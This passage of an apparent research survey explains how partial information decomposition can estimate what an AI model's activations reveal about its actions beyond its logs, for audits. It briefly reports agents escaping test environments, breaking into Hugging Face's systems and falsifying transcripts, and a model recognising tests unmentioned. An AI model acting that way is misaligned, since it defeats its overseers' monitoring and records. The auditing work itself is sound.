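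Almost all of this error ends up in synergy, because redundancy and unique information have to add up to the single-source figures, which are nearly right. This inflates the estimated value of internal access by the same amount, about 0.18 bits, even if the activation clusters are random labels. For a model that approves half of all invoices, a guess that is right 74 per cent of the time would provide about as much information about the decision.

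The formula also underestimates the bias here because it assumes that every combination occurs many times, whereas 10,000 records spread over 2,500 pairs of clusters average only four per pair. If the clusters are equally common and unrelated to the action, a direct calculation gives a bias of about 0.22 bits.

Sampling bias has little effect on the poker study, Frey, Williams and Albino's *Cognitive information encryption in the expert management of strategic uncertainty* (2016). Its coarse categories give a table of 3 × 3 × 3 cells for each type of player and each stake. Even with only 10,000 hands in a table, the estimated joint information would be about 0.001 bits too high. The missing cards are a far greater concern than the number of hands.

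### Correcting the bias

*Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, by Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), examines how sampling bias divides among the four parts. For a target with A states and two sources with B states each, the bias of synergy grows in proportion to A × B²/N, while the bias of redundancy grows at most in proportion to A × B/N. Lorenz and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with BROJA, I_min and MMI. Under these definitions, redundancy depends only on how each source relates to the target, so estimating it takes much less data than estimating the full three-way table.

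Correcting for bias can reverse a conclusion. In recordings from 6,209 pairs of neurons in the auditory cortex of mice, synergy was higher than redundancy in the uncorrected estimates but lower in the corrected ones. In another dataset, a macaque listened to 399 short sounds about 108 times each. Even with those roughly 43,000 records, the bias in synergy was about eight times the corrected value.

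Lorenz and colleagues describe two corrections for binned data. In shuffle subtraction, the analyst randomly reassigns the targets to the records, which destroys any real relationship, then repeats the calculation and subtracts the remaining information as an estimate of the bias. In quadratic extrapolation, the analyst repeats the calculation on halves and quarters of the data, fits a curve to the results and extends it to an infinite number of records. With enough data, shuffling tends to remove slightly too much synergy and extrapolation slightly too little, so Lorenz and colleagues recommend a weighted combination. With 512 records, and the same number of categories for the target and each source, the combination was accurate for up to six categories each, compared with two without correction.

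Their rule of thumb is that the corrections work well when N is greater than 4 × A × B². For the auditor with 50 clusters per source and a binary action, that means more than 20,000 records, twice as many as in the example. For a poker table, it means more than 108. The records should also be independent. A thousand tokens from one transcript don't count as a thousand records, because they all depend on the same prompt.

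An auditor who only wants to know whether activations and actions are related may be better off without bias correction. Ince and colleagues point out that corrections add random variation, which makes a weak relationship harder to detect. The auditor can instead compare the uncorrected estimate with estimates from many shuffled copies of the data. Correction is essential when the size of the estimate matters.

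### Why not bin every coordinate?

Binning each coordinate of a hidden state keeps more detail than clustering, which reduces the state to a single label, but it creates too many possible states for the plug-in calculation. With only two bins per coordinate, 20 coordinates give more than a million possible states, and 4,096 coordinates give 2^4096, a number with 1,234 digits. With that many possible states, probably no two records would share one, so each observed state would occur with exactly one action. The calculation would therefore indicate that the hidden state completely determines the action, even if the action were random.

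Leaving the numbers unbinned doesn't solve the problem, as researchers learned from an earlier dispute. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted the activations of small neural networks into bins and measured how much information each layer contained about the input. They reported that training has two phases, in which the layers first gain information about the correct label and then lose information about the input. They linked the second phase, "compression", to the networks' ability to handle new data.

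Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found that compression depended mainly on the activation function. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used one that levels off at −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, more activations end up near these limits and fall into the same few bins. Networks whose activation function doesn't level off in this way generally showed no compression, yet could handle new data just as well.

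In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) explained why the original measurements couldn't have shown mutual information falling during training. In a deterministic network with continuous activations, the true mutual information between input and layer is typically either infinite or a constant that doesn't depend on the weights. The binned estimate instead tracks how tightly the activations cluster. They proposed adding a little noise to each unit, which makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights, and they still found compression in some of these noisy networks.

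The same applies to a language model whose hidden states identify the text at every layer. If a binned estimate of the information about the text rises or falls from one layer to the next, the change comes from how the vectors are arranged relative to the bins, not from a gain or loss of mutual information. That arrangement may well interest an auditor, because it affects what a simple monitor can read.

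### BROJA by optimisation

*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives two ways to carry out BROJA's search over joint distributions that preserve each source's relation to the target. The first, CVX, treats the search as a convex optimisation problem, so any minimum the software finds is the true minimum. With 50 clusters per source and two actions, there are 5,000 unknown probabilities, which is manageable. However, CVX works only for small sets of categories, and its answer is exact only for the table it receives, so errors from binning or from too few records carry over into the result.

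Their second method, BATCH, is for larger datasets. It uses a neural network to represent the joint distribution and a normalisation step to make that distribution satisfy the required source-target relations. In *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023) object that Liang and colleagues didn't compare their estimates with known answers for high-dimensional data or examine the estimates for bias.

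Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, later included BATCH in a comparison on artificial datasets with a discrete target and a known decomposition. When all the information was unique to one source, BATCH attributed it to the correct source but estimated only a little over half the true amount. When all the information was synergy, with a true value of 0.56, BATCH estimated 0.15 of synergy and 0.11 of redundancy, although the true redundancy was zero.

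### Continuous variables without bins

Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables*, extended BROJA to continuous variables. They first replace each value by its rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This leaves mutual information unchanged, because ranking only stretches or squeezes the scale. They then fit a copula, which describes how two ranked variables vary together, to each target-source pair. Keeping these two copulas fixed, they vary how the sources depend on each other at each value of the target to find the dependence that minimises the conditional mutual information.

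In the experiments, a small neural network supplies a single correlation for each value of the target. The exact quantity is hard to calculate, so the software minimises an upper bound, which a second network helps compute. For three Gaussian variables, the only continuous case with an exact answer for comparison, the estimates closely matched the true values over a range of correlations.

According to Pakman and colleagues, errors can arise because the fitted copulas have the wrong shape or because the bound remains above the true minimum. The second error makes the estimate of unique information too high, and allowing only one correlation per target value also tends to raise it. When the mutual informations are held fixed, overestimating unique information means underestimating synergy, whereas sampling error in binned data leads to overestimating it.

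As presented, the method takes one number for the target and one for each source. An auditor could supply one score from a classifier run on the log and another from a probe on the activations, but the result would describe only those two scores and leave out any information that the classifier or probe did not capture.

### Gaussian estimators

If all the variables are Gaussian, their means and covariances describe them completely, so they don't need to be binned and can have many dimensions. Venkatesh and colleagues estimate one covariance matrix for the target and both sources. They keep the covariances between each source and the target fixed, and adjust those between the two sources in small steps to minimise the joint information. The number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of dimensions instead of exponentially.

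They tested the method on systems with known answers. In one test they joined two independent copies of a system, which should double every part of the decomposition, and repeated this until the target and each source had 128 dimensions. The estimates doubled each time, with only small relative errors. They also tested the method on simulated counts of nerve impulses, which are not Gaussian. With a million samples, the estimates came close to the true values.

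The tests with up to 128 dimensions used the true covariances. When the covariances are estimated from data, the bias returns. Venkatesh and colleagues proposed the first correction for PID, which shrinks the non-synergistic information (R + U_O + U_H) by the same percentage as the total. The correction seemed to work in examples with 10 dimensions per variable, but they called it a heuristic. Lorenz and colleagues later showed that the non-synergistic part has much less bias than the total, so the correction shrinks it too far and leaves too much synergy and redundancy. In their simulations, the remaining error could reach 30 to 40 per cent of the true total.

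Their alternative averages two estimates of the bias, one from shuffled data and one from artificial data drawn from the fitted Gaussian distribution. They recommend more than 12 records per dimension when the target and both sources have the same number of dimensions, which is about four per dimension of the whole system. By that standard, an auditor comparing 4,096-number activation vectors with equally long numerical summaries of the log needs roughly 33,000 records.

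Venkatesh and colleagues searched only among Gaussian distributions, so they could not rule out a lower minimum among other distributions. Zhao and colleagues proved that there is no lower minimum if each source is jointly Gaussian with the target. Their algorithm, Thin-PID, ran more than ten times as fast on large problems and differed from the known answers by less than 10⁻¹² in two-dimensional tests.

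In October 2026, Sheelo, Golan and Pakman, in *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026), removed the search altogether. Their formula compares how much uncertainty about the target each source leaves, one direction of the target at a time. If λ_i is the variance that the log leaves in direction i, divided by the variance that the hidden state leaves, then

U_H = ½ Σ max(0, log₂ λ_i)

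If the hidden state leaves a quarter as much variance unexplained in one direction as the log does, λ is 4 and that direction contributes 1 bit to U_H. Directions in which the log leaves less variance unexplained contribute to U_O instead. Sheelo and colleagues also show that U_H equals the one-way secret key rate in this Gaussian setting, whereas in general it is only an upper limit on that rate.

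Sheelo and colleagues applied the formula to brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. The sources were the left and right primary visual cortex, the target was a later visual area, and the three together had about 2,800 to 3,700 dimensions. The full analysis with bias correction took 14.5 minutes, compared with a projected 21 days for Thin-PID. For the target in the left hemisphere, correction lowered the average synergy from 73.4 bits to 23.6 and the total from 242.2 bits to 115.1. When they shuffled the target, which should leave no information, the uncorrected total was 127.2 bits, and synergy was the largest part. Correction brought each part to within about 1 bit of zero on average. Each person had seen 8,779 to 9,841 different images, or about three per dimension, which is below the recommended four. They caution that the correction still needs validation at these sizes.

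### What a Gaussian estimate misses

This precision doesn't help if the data are far from Gaussian. In the exclusive-or case, the covariance between any two of the three bits is zero, so a Gaussian estimate gives zero for every kind of information. For the hidden state H = 2(t xor r) + t, it gives 0.16 bits of unique information and no synergy, which is the right kind of information but less than a sixth of the correct amount. Lorenz and colleagues also warn that Gaussian PID can give inaccurate values for discrete data, and they found extremely low information with it in two of their sets of neural recordings.

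When the target is a single number, Gaussian BROJA is the same as MMI and needs no special algorithm, so it offers something new only for targets with several dimensions, such as the model's scores for many possible actions. The Gaussian methods also assume that no source determines the target exactly, because the information would then be infinite. A model calculates its token scores directly from its final vector, so an auditor who used that vector as a source and the scores as the target would violate this assumption.

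Zhao and colleagues try to overcome the Gaussian restriction with Flow-PID, which uses normalizing flows, neural networks that learn exactly reversible transformations of data. One flow transforms the target and another transforms each source. They are trained to make each transformed source as close as possible to jointly Gaussian with the transformed target. Because the transformations are reversible, they leave the true PID unchanged. Thin-PID then calculates the parts from the transformed data.

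To test this, they started with Gaussian variables whose parts they knew and distorted them with reversible non-linear functions. If we treat the first source as the hidden state and the second as the log, we can add up the reported parts to get the value of internal access, U_H + S:

| Dimensions of hidden state, log and target | True value | Flow-PID | Gaussian PID without flows |
|---|---|---|---|
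| 2, 2, 2 | 1.64 | 1.02 | 0.31 |
| 10, 5, 2 | 1.12 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| 30, 10, 2 | 2.43 | 1.30 | 0.19 |
| 100, 60, 2 | 1.58 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

Flow-PID does much better than the plain Gaussian method, which missed most of the information even with a million samples. But Flow-PID still recovers only 39 to 69 per cent of the true value, and does worst with the most dimensions. Zhao and colleagues describe its results as matching the truth in relative terms. That may be enough to identify the largest part, but not to tell a company that its model's activations add only 0.6 bits to what can be learned from the log.

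Discrete actions are also difficult, because no reversible transformation can turn "approve" and "refer" into a Gaussian variable. In the artificial dataset with 0.56 of synergy and a discrete target, Flow-PID estimated the synergy at 0.30, twice BATCH's estimate, and the redundancy at 0.12 when there was none. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy depends heavily on how well the flows work, and that errors may grow with more complicated data or fewer samples.

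*Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) provides formulas for more than two sources, which an auditor would need to treat the log, the activations and a concealed instruction separately. *DIPHINE* (2026) uses diffusion models to estimate integrated information decomposition, a related method for following how information moves through a system over time.

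### Learned codes

One can train a network to choose the bins instead of choosing them by hand. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) converts a hidden state into a string of bits. A matrix maps the hidden state to a list of numbers, by default four times as long, and each number becomes 1 if it is at least zero and 0 otherwise. A second matrix reconstructs the hidden state from the bits. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total entropy of the bits and any correlation between them, so that the bits contain as little information as possible beyond what the reconstruction needs.

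If the bits are nearly independent, their separate entropies add up to the entropy of the whole code, so there is no need to count combinations. Cho and colleagues tested this on artificial vectors, each the sum of a random selection from r fixed directions. The true entropy is r bits, and the estimates followed it closely, but they were clearly too high without the penalties. The researchers then applied the method to a small Llama model and 262,144 texts, and found that the entropy of a layer's hidden states rises with the length of the preceding text and then levels off.

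These tests concern the entropy of the hidden states, but a PID also requires their relation to a target. The default code for a vector of 4,096 numbers has 16,384 bits, so an auditor who wants to count combinations still has to select or cluster them. Rounding also loses information. Cho and colleagues offer a version that reduces the loss by using several bits per number, but its code is longer.

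A code that reconstructs the hidden state well may leave out the part that matters. If we allow only one bit for H = 2(t xor r) + t, the code with the smallest squared error is the median split, because t xor r accounts for most of the variation in H. A network trained to reconstruct H from one bit would therefore learn the same categories that create 1 bit of false synergy. With two bits, it could preserve all of H. In a real model, the code could lose a concealed flag in the same way if the flag has a small effect on the activations but a large effect on the action.

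Training the code to predict the action avoids this problem. Lorenz and colleagues tried something similar with groups of ten neurons, using a classifier to reduce each group's activity before sorting it into categories, and their corrections gave accurate results even with few trials. However, a classifier trained on the hidden state alone isn't trained to keep information that is useful only in combination with the log, so it can miss real synergy. In the exclusive-or case, the hidden state alone doesn't help predict the action, so the classifier's output would contain no trace of the synergy. An auditor could train codes of both kinds and compare the results, but if synergy appears only with the codes trained for reconstruction, the auditor still can't tell whether it is real.

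### Checking an estimate on real data

Artificial data can show that a method fails, but success on it doesn't guarantee that the method will work on a real model. Zhao and colleagues say that the true parts are unknown for real datasets and may be impossible to determine. They applied their method, Flow-PID, to MOSI, a collection of video clips labelled by the speaker's sentiment, using the picture and the sound as sources. Flow-PID gave 0.58 of redundancy and 0.44 of synergy, while the earlier methods of Liang and colleagues gave 0.03 and 0.76. Without a known answer for MOSI, we can't tell which estimates are more accurate.

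Zhao and colleagues rely on indirect checks. For questions about images, Flow-PID found mostly synergy, as expected, since the answer usually depends on both the question and the picture. They also argue that BATCH's totals are suspiciously low, often under 0.5, for datasets where models exceed 75 per cent accuracy. This argument is weaker than it seems, because 75 per cent accuracy on a balanced yes/no target requires only 0.19 bits.

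Real recordings can include cases where the right answer must be zero. Lorenz and colleagues used magnetic recordings of brain activity from 30 people, made before and after they saw an image at some angle. Activity from before the image appeared can't contain information about its angle, yet the uncorrected estimate for three visual areas showed a relatively large amount of information, including synergy. The corrections removed it. After the image appeared, the uncorrected estimate of synergy was substantial, but the corrected one was still too small to distinguish from zero.

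An auditor can run the same check on a language model. Before each run, the auditor picks one of two supplier names at random and inserts it near the end of the invoice. The target is the choice of name, and the sources are the log and the activations up to the token before the name. The true information is zero, so if the estimate is clearly above zero, either chance patterns have inflated it or the recording includes the name or later tokens.

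## Logs and activations recorded separately or selectively

The estimates so far assume that the log, hidden state and action are observed jointly, meaning that each record contains all three from the same episode (one run of the model on one task). Logs and activations from separate runs don't meet this condition, even if the prompts are the same, because the software samples tokens at random and two runs can end in different actions.

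A company that keeps the weights and the complete text can create joint records later by running the text through the model again. This wasn't possible after an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their closed test environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that investigators from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Even with access to the model, running a falsified transcript through it would produce activations for text that differs from the original.

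### Who has which records

Ordinary users have the prompts and replies from their own conversations, and outside evaluators whom a company invites to test a model often have little more. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that these evaluators can often only send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. OpenAI confirms in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it gave several organisations direct access to this reasoning. Evaluators also tend to have days rather than weeks for testing. Two groups that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

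Access to activations is rarer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. The European code gives activations as an example of what "adequate access" may include, but interpretations differ on which evaluators are entitled to that access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) applies the provision to independent evaluators, while Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes it as covering a company's in-house evaluators.

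In practice, the developer is usually the only party with joint records. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's tests of its model Mythos Preview, in which activation readings suggested that the model recognised a test without mentioning it in 6.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.8 per cent in which it did mention it. Anthropic needed both the activations and the transcript from the same episode to identify the unmentioned cases.

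Outside evaluators may be gaining deeper access. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that frontier AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving them access similar to that of employees. OpenAI signed its first agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judges that they fall short of that commitment. The usual objection to deeper access is that it would expose trade secrets. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes secure hardware and an interface that gives evaluators analytical results without the raw parameters. For a decomposition, the interface would only need to release a category or score for each episode's activations, which the evaluator could match with the log and the action.

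### What two separate datasets can show

Suppose an auditor has logs and the company has activations, both labelled with the model's actions but from different episodes. The auditor can calculate I(T;O) and the company I(T;H). Together, they can also use BROJA to calculate redundancy and both kinds of unique information, because these depend only on how each source relates to the target. In *Quantifying unique information* (2013), the preprint that introduced BROJA, Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues justify this with Blackwell's comparison of decisions, in which the auditor uses only one record at a time. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) traces the idea to game theory, where someone with unique information must be able to prove that her variable contains something the other doesn't.

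We can also calculate redundancy with I_min and MMI from the two datasets alone, while shared exclusions requires joint records. For example, the exclusive-or and three independent coin tosses look identical if we examine each source separately with the target, but shared exclusions gives a redundancy of −0.58 bits for the exclusive-or and zero for the coin tosses.

In general, none of the definitions can recover the actual amount of synergy from the two datasets. Under BROJA, the datasets can't show whether there is any synergy, because some joint distribution with no synergy always fits them both. Bertschinger and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they think synergy should concern only what the sources reveal together.

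With separate records, the auditor can calculate U_H under BROJA but not the value of internal access, U_H + S, which was the most reliable figure with joint records. U_H is still useful as a lower bound on that value.

The two datasets must describe the same model doing the same kind of work. If the model approves half of the invoices in one dataset and 90 per cent in the other, no joint distribution fits both. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Their logs would not match activations the developer recorded from earlier versions.

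### Adding unlabelled pairs

A third dataset, with logs and activations from the same episodes but without the target, can narrow the range for synergy. The target could be missing if, for example, an expert has to judge whether an answer was deceptive. *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* (Liang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) studies the same problem with sources such as images and captions. It uses BROJA and gives two lower bounds and one upper bound on synergy.

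The lower bound from redundancy is

S ≥ R − I(O;H) + min over r of I_r(O;H|T)

where r ranges over all joint distributions that fit the three datasets. The sources show synergy if they are more closely related once we know the target than redundancy can account for.

The lower bound from disagreement uses two classifiers, one trained on the log and one on the activations. Let α be the average squared difference between their predicted probabilities, summed over the possible actions. Then

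S ≥ α/2 − max(U_O, U_H)

If the two classifiers often disagree, at least one source must add information beyond what the other provides. Any of that added information that isn't unique to one source must be synergy.

The upper bound asks how much the two sources together could possibly reveal:

S ≤ Ent(O,H) + Ent(T) − min over r of Ent_r(O,H,T) − R − U_O − U_H

Ideally, r would again fit all three datasets. But finding the minimum is then NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large table. Liang and colleagues therefore require r to fit only the unlabelled pairs and the overall frequency of each action. This simpler problem, called minimum-entropy coupling, has fast approximations.

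### A small example

Suppose the model approves half of all invoices. The auditor's labelled logs predict its action correctly 90 per cent of the time, whichever action it takes. The company's labelled activations, reduced to a single yes/no reading, are equally accurate. Both sources relate to the action in the same way, so neither has unique information and R is 0.531 bits. These two datasets alone don't determine synergy, which could be anywhere from zero, if both sources are always wrong on the same invoices, to 0.269 bits, if they are never wrong on the same invoice.

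The auditor and the company then compare unlabelled pairs and find that the two predictions agree in 82 per cent of episodes, so exactly one is wrong in the other 18 per cent. Each source is wrong in 10 per cent of episodes. Adding the two error rates gives 20 per cent, which counts joint mistakes twice, so both sources are wrong in 1 per cent of episodes. The only remaining unknown is how these joint mistakes divide between approvals and referrals. Trying every possible division gives a range for synergy of 0.211 to 0.223 bits. There is no unique information, so this narrow range, found without any complete records, also gives the value of internal access.

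In the exclusive-or case, the same three datasets look exactly as they would if all three bits were independent, so they are consistent with any synergy from 0 to 1 bit.

| | Two 90% predictors with independent errors | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from redundancy | 0.211 | 0 |
| Lower bound from disagreement | 0.115 | 0 |
| True synergy | 0.211 | 1 |
| Upper bound | 0.469 | 1 |
| Full range that fits the three datasets | 0.211 to 0.223 | 0 to 1 |

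Liang and colleagues report a redundancy bound of 1 for the exclusive-or, but their formula gives 0. The discrepancy matters because an auditor would hope to detect a concealed instruction that works like an exclusive-or.

In the first example, the upper bound is higher than the 0.269 bits that the labelled datasets already allowed, because it ignores how each source relates to the action. When there are only a few categories, an auditor should calculate the full range directly.

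### How tight the bounds were

Liang and colleagues tested the bounds on 100,000 random distributions of three bits. The lower bounds were 0.18 below the true synergy on average, and the upper bound was 0.62 above it. They also used ten real datasets, for which they sorted each source into clusters and then calculated the "true" synergy from complete records. The table shows five of these datasets, with the higher of the two lower bounds for each.

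| Task | Lower bound | Synergy | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and emotion in videos (MOSEI) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Humour in recorded talks (UR-FUNNY) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Sarcasm in videos (MUSTARD) | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Patient outcomes (MIMIC) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Types of app screen (ENRICO) | 0.01 | 1.02 | 2.09 |

The lower bound for sarcasm was the highest of all ten. Liang and colleagues say that their estimates correlate well with the true values, and cite 1.05 for ENRICO and 0.21 for MIMIC, which are the midpoints between the bounds. But the midpoint for MOSEI is 0.49, about 16 times the true value, so an auditor shouldn't use midpoints as estimates.

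The reported results for the disagreement bound also omit a factor of one half that the proof applies to α. In the example with two 90 per cent predictors, omitting it would give a "lower bound" of 0.230 bits, which is above the true synergy. Including it would lower the bound for sarcasm from 0.11 to about 0.05. The proof also assumes that squared differences obey the triangle inequality, which they don't. Replacing the half with 0.36 avoids this assumption and lowers the bound in the example from 0.115 to 0.083 bits.

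The redundancy bound is better than the tests suggest. As defined, it is the lowest synergy that fits the three datasets, so no valid bound from the same data can be higher. Yet the disagreement bound was usually closer to the truth in the tests on random distributions. Apart from the missing half, a likely reason is that Liang and colleagues left out one of the three datasets when they calculated the redundancy bound. They report a value of −0.3 for one distribution, although the lowest possible synergy can't be negative. An auditor should use the redundancy bound with all three datasets.

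### Activations saved only for some episodes

A company may record outputs and activations together, but only for some episodes. Activations take up a lot of space, so it might save them only when a monitor flags something or when an agent finishes its task. Whether a record exists then depends on the behaviour being studied.

The next table shows the two 90 per cent predictors under several saving rules, assuming their errors are independent. The model's behaviour is the same in every row.

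| Episodes saved | I(T;O) | I(T;H) | I(T;O,H) | Value of internal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.742 | 0.211 |
| Only referrals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All referrals and a random tenth of approvals | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.309 | 0.114 |
| Only those where the log predicts "refer" | 0 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| Only those where the two predictions disagree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the company saves only referrals, the action never varies, so there is nothing to predict. If it also saves a random tenth of approvals, the auditor can count each saved approval ten times and recover the first row. Even without this correction, the auditor can tell whether a source has any unique information, because Bertschinger and colleagues point out that this doesn't depend on how common each action is, as long as every action occurs.

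The fourth row shows what happens when a monitor reads the log to decide which records to save. In the saved records, the log always predicts "refer", so it seems to contain no information, and redundancy disappears. The calculated value of internal access is correct only because this example treats approvals and referrals symmetrically. In general, the saved records can't show what the activations would have added when the log looked harmless, which is when an auditor would most want to know.

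The last row might come from a company that saves only difficult cases for review. In those records, each source is right half the time, so neither appears useful.

Selection can also create spurious information. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the model makes a referral, independently of the log and the activations, and a monitor of the activations raises an alarm at random in half of all episodes. The company saves only episodes with a referral or an alarm. A saved episode without an alarm must then be a referral, so the activations seem to have 0.25 bits of unique information about the action.

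I(T;O) and I(T;O,H) must be calculated from the same episodes. If an auditor has every log but only some activations, and calculates I(T;O) from all the logs but I(T;O,H) from only the episodes with saved activations, the results can't be compared. With the rule in the fourth row, subtracting the first from the second gives 0.211 − 0.531 = −0.320 bits for the value of internal access, which cannot be negative.

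Saving only finished episodes can be as misleading as saving only flagged ones. If a safety system stops an agent whenever it tries something forbidden, the finished episodes contain no such attempts, however often they occur.

### A complete random subsample

The simplest remedy is to choose episodes at random before they begin and save everything about them, whether or not they finish or raise an alarm. The saved episodes then represent all episodes, apart from sampling error, and the auditor should analyse only those. Including the others with their activations marked "not observed", as the poker study did with missing cards, can produce false synergy even when the saved episodes were chosen at random.

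With 50 clusters per source and two actions, the earlier rule of thumb requires more than 20,000 records, about 2 per cent of a million episodes. For a model of Gaperon's size, saving the vector after every layer at 16 bits per number would take about 5 terabytes for 20,000 transcripts of a thousand tokens each. If the company instead keeps the weights and the complete text, it can choose the sample later and recompute the activations.

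A random sample contains few examples of rare behaviour. If one episode in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 20,000 will include only about 20 harmful ones. The company can instead save every flagged episode and a random share of the rest, provided it records what that share was. The auditor then gives each unflagged record more weight to make up for the ones the company didn't save.

Even a complete random sample can't prove that something never happened. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers should be able to make with confidence, including that a model never attempted to subvert its developers during internal use. Flagged episodes alone can't support this claim, because they exclude any attempt that the monitor missed. If a random sample of 20,000 episodes contains no attempts, and the auditor would have recognised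 one, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.015 per cent, which could still mean up to 150 attempts in a million episodes.

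## Measurements on trained networks

Researchers have applied PID to what language models write, to the activity of units inside them, and to the relation between a model's inputs and its answers. These applications show how the method behaves on real models, where nobody knows the correct answer in advance, though none of them is an audit. In most of them, the weak point is the step before the decomposition, where researchers turn long vectors or passages of text into something they can count.

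### Networks with discrete activations

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, avoided this problem by building small networks whose activations could take only a few values, both during and after training. The states they counted were therefore the ones the networks computed with. In the dispute over compression, the analysts had instead added bins afterwards, and their estimates depended on the choice of bins.

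Representational complexity, a quantity derived from PID, is the average number of neurons that must be observed together to obtain a piece of information about the task. If every neuron in a layer copies the correct label, the complexity is 1, because any single neuron provides the label. If the label is the exclusive-or of two neurons, the complexity is 2. In small networks, representational complexity fell over the course of training and from each layer to the next, so the later layers of a trained network made information about the task available from fewer neurons. This would help a monitor that can read only a few neurons.

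Ehrlich and colleagues sampled or grouped neurons to analyse moderately larger networks, because the number of parts grows quickly with the number of neurons. For networks as large as those companies use, they suggest either proving that results from small networks carry over or finding a way to calculate the complexity without every part. The activations of a large language model are also discrete in principle, but they have far too many possible states to count.

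### Agents that guess numbers

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses only the agents' outputs. Ten agents play the game mentioned earlier, in which they try to make their numbers add up to a hidden total. The sources are two agents' current guesses, and the target is the pair of guesses they make in the next round. Riedl subtracted an equal share of the hidden total from each guess and sorted the results into two bins, so the data for each pair of agents fill a table of 2 × 2 × 4 cells. The main analysis uses I_min, with MMI as a check, although Riedl and Rosas later describe MMI as the main measure.

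The experiment had 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. A third of the groups received plain instructions. In another third, each agent also had an invented persona, and in the rest, each agent had a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do. The groups succeeded about equally often in all three conditions. In every condition, synergy between pairs of agents was higher than in shuffled data.

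Shuffling was essential because the games are short. One of Riedl's checks uses only the first 15 rounds, which leaves 14 transitions per pair, while the rule of thumb from Lorenz and colleagues would require more than 64. The first-order formula gives an upward bias of 0.46 bits in the total information.

Riedl also tested whole groups. If V is the group's total error and X_k is the guess of agent k, the test uses

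I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X_k now; V next)

A positive value means that the group's error predicts its own next value better than the individual guesses do when their contributions are added up. About 3.5 per cent of groups were significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than expected by chance, but a test combining all 600 groups gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. This can happen if most groups differ slightly from the comparison data in the same direction. The difference could be a weak real effect or a small error in the comparison data that repeats in every group.

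The pairwise result has a separate problem because its target consists of two variables. Suppose two agents ignore each other and each one's next guess depends only on its own last guess. The simplest version of this is the two-bit copy, for which I_min and MMI both give positive synergy and BROJA gives zero, so the agreement between Riedl's two measures is little reassurance. A better control would shift each agent's guesses in time relative to the others', which keeps the agents' habits but breaks any coordination. Riedl describes such a control, but the main corrected estimates use data shuffled in blocks of two rounds. That shuffle breaks only about half of the transitions from one round to the next, so subtracting the shuffled estimate could leave some of the false synergy in place. Riedl also removed trends over time and used a baseline without synergy between agents, and the result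 held.

Even real synergy need not mean that the agents take account of each other. For example, two agents might guess high or low at random in a game where the total is too high only if both guess high. Each then goes lower after "too high" and higher otherwise. Their next move is a logical AND of their current guesses, which has 0.5 bits of synergy under I_min, but this synergy comes from the game's feedback rule. Riedl similarly warns that synergy is a property of how the parts of a system interact and doesn't imply sophisticated thinking.

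The guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error better than in shuffled data only when the agents were instructed to think about others, and even then adding a third agent to the best pair contributed almost nothing. The evidence that the instruction improved performance by raising synergy was marginal (p = 0.053). Larger models from other companies behaved much like GPT-4.1, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama model mostly kept alternating between guessing too high and too low.

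### Repetition in written reasoning

In October 2026 Halder, Zhang and Dutta applied PID to the reasoning that models write before they answer. Their method, SLIDER, which they present in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, takes one step of the reasoning as one source and all earlier steps as the other. The target is the final answer. If a step mostly repeats what the model has already worked out, its information about the answer should be redundant. They therefore score each step by

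R − η × max{U_step, S}

where U_step is the step's unique information and η is a constant of at least 1. A positive score marks the step as repetitive.

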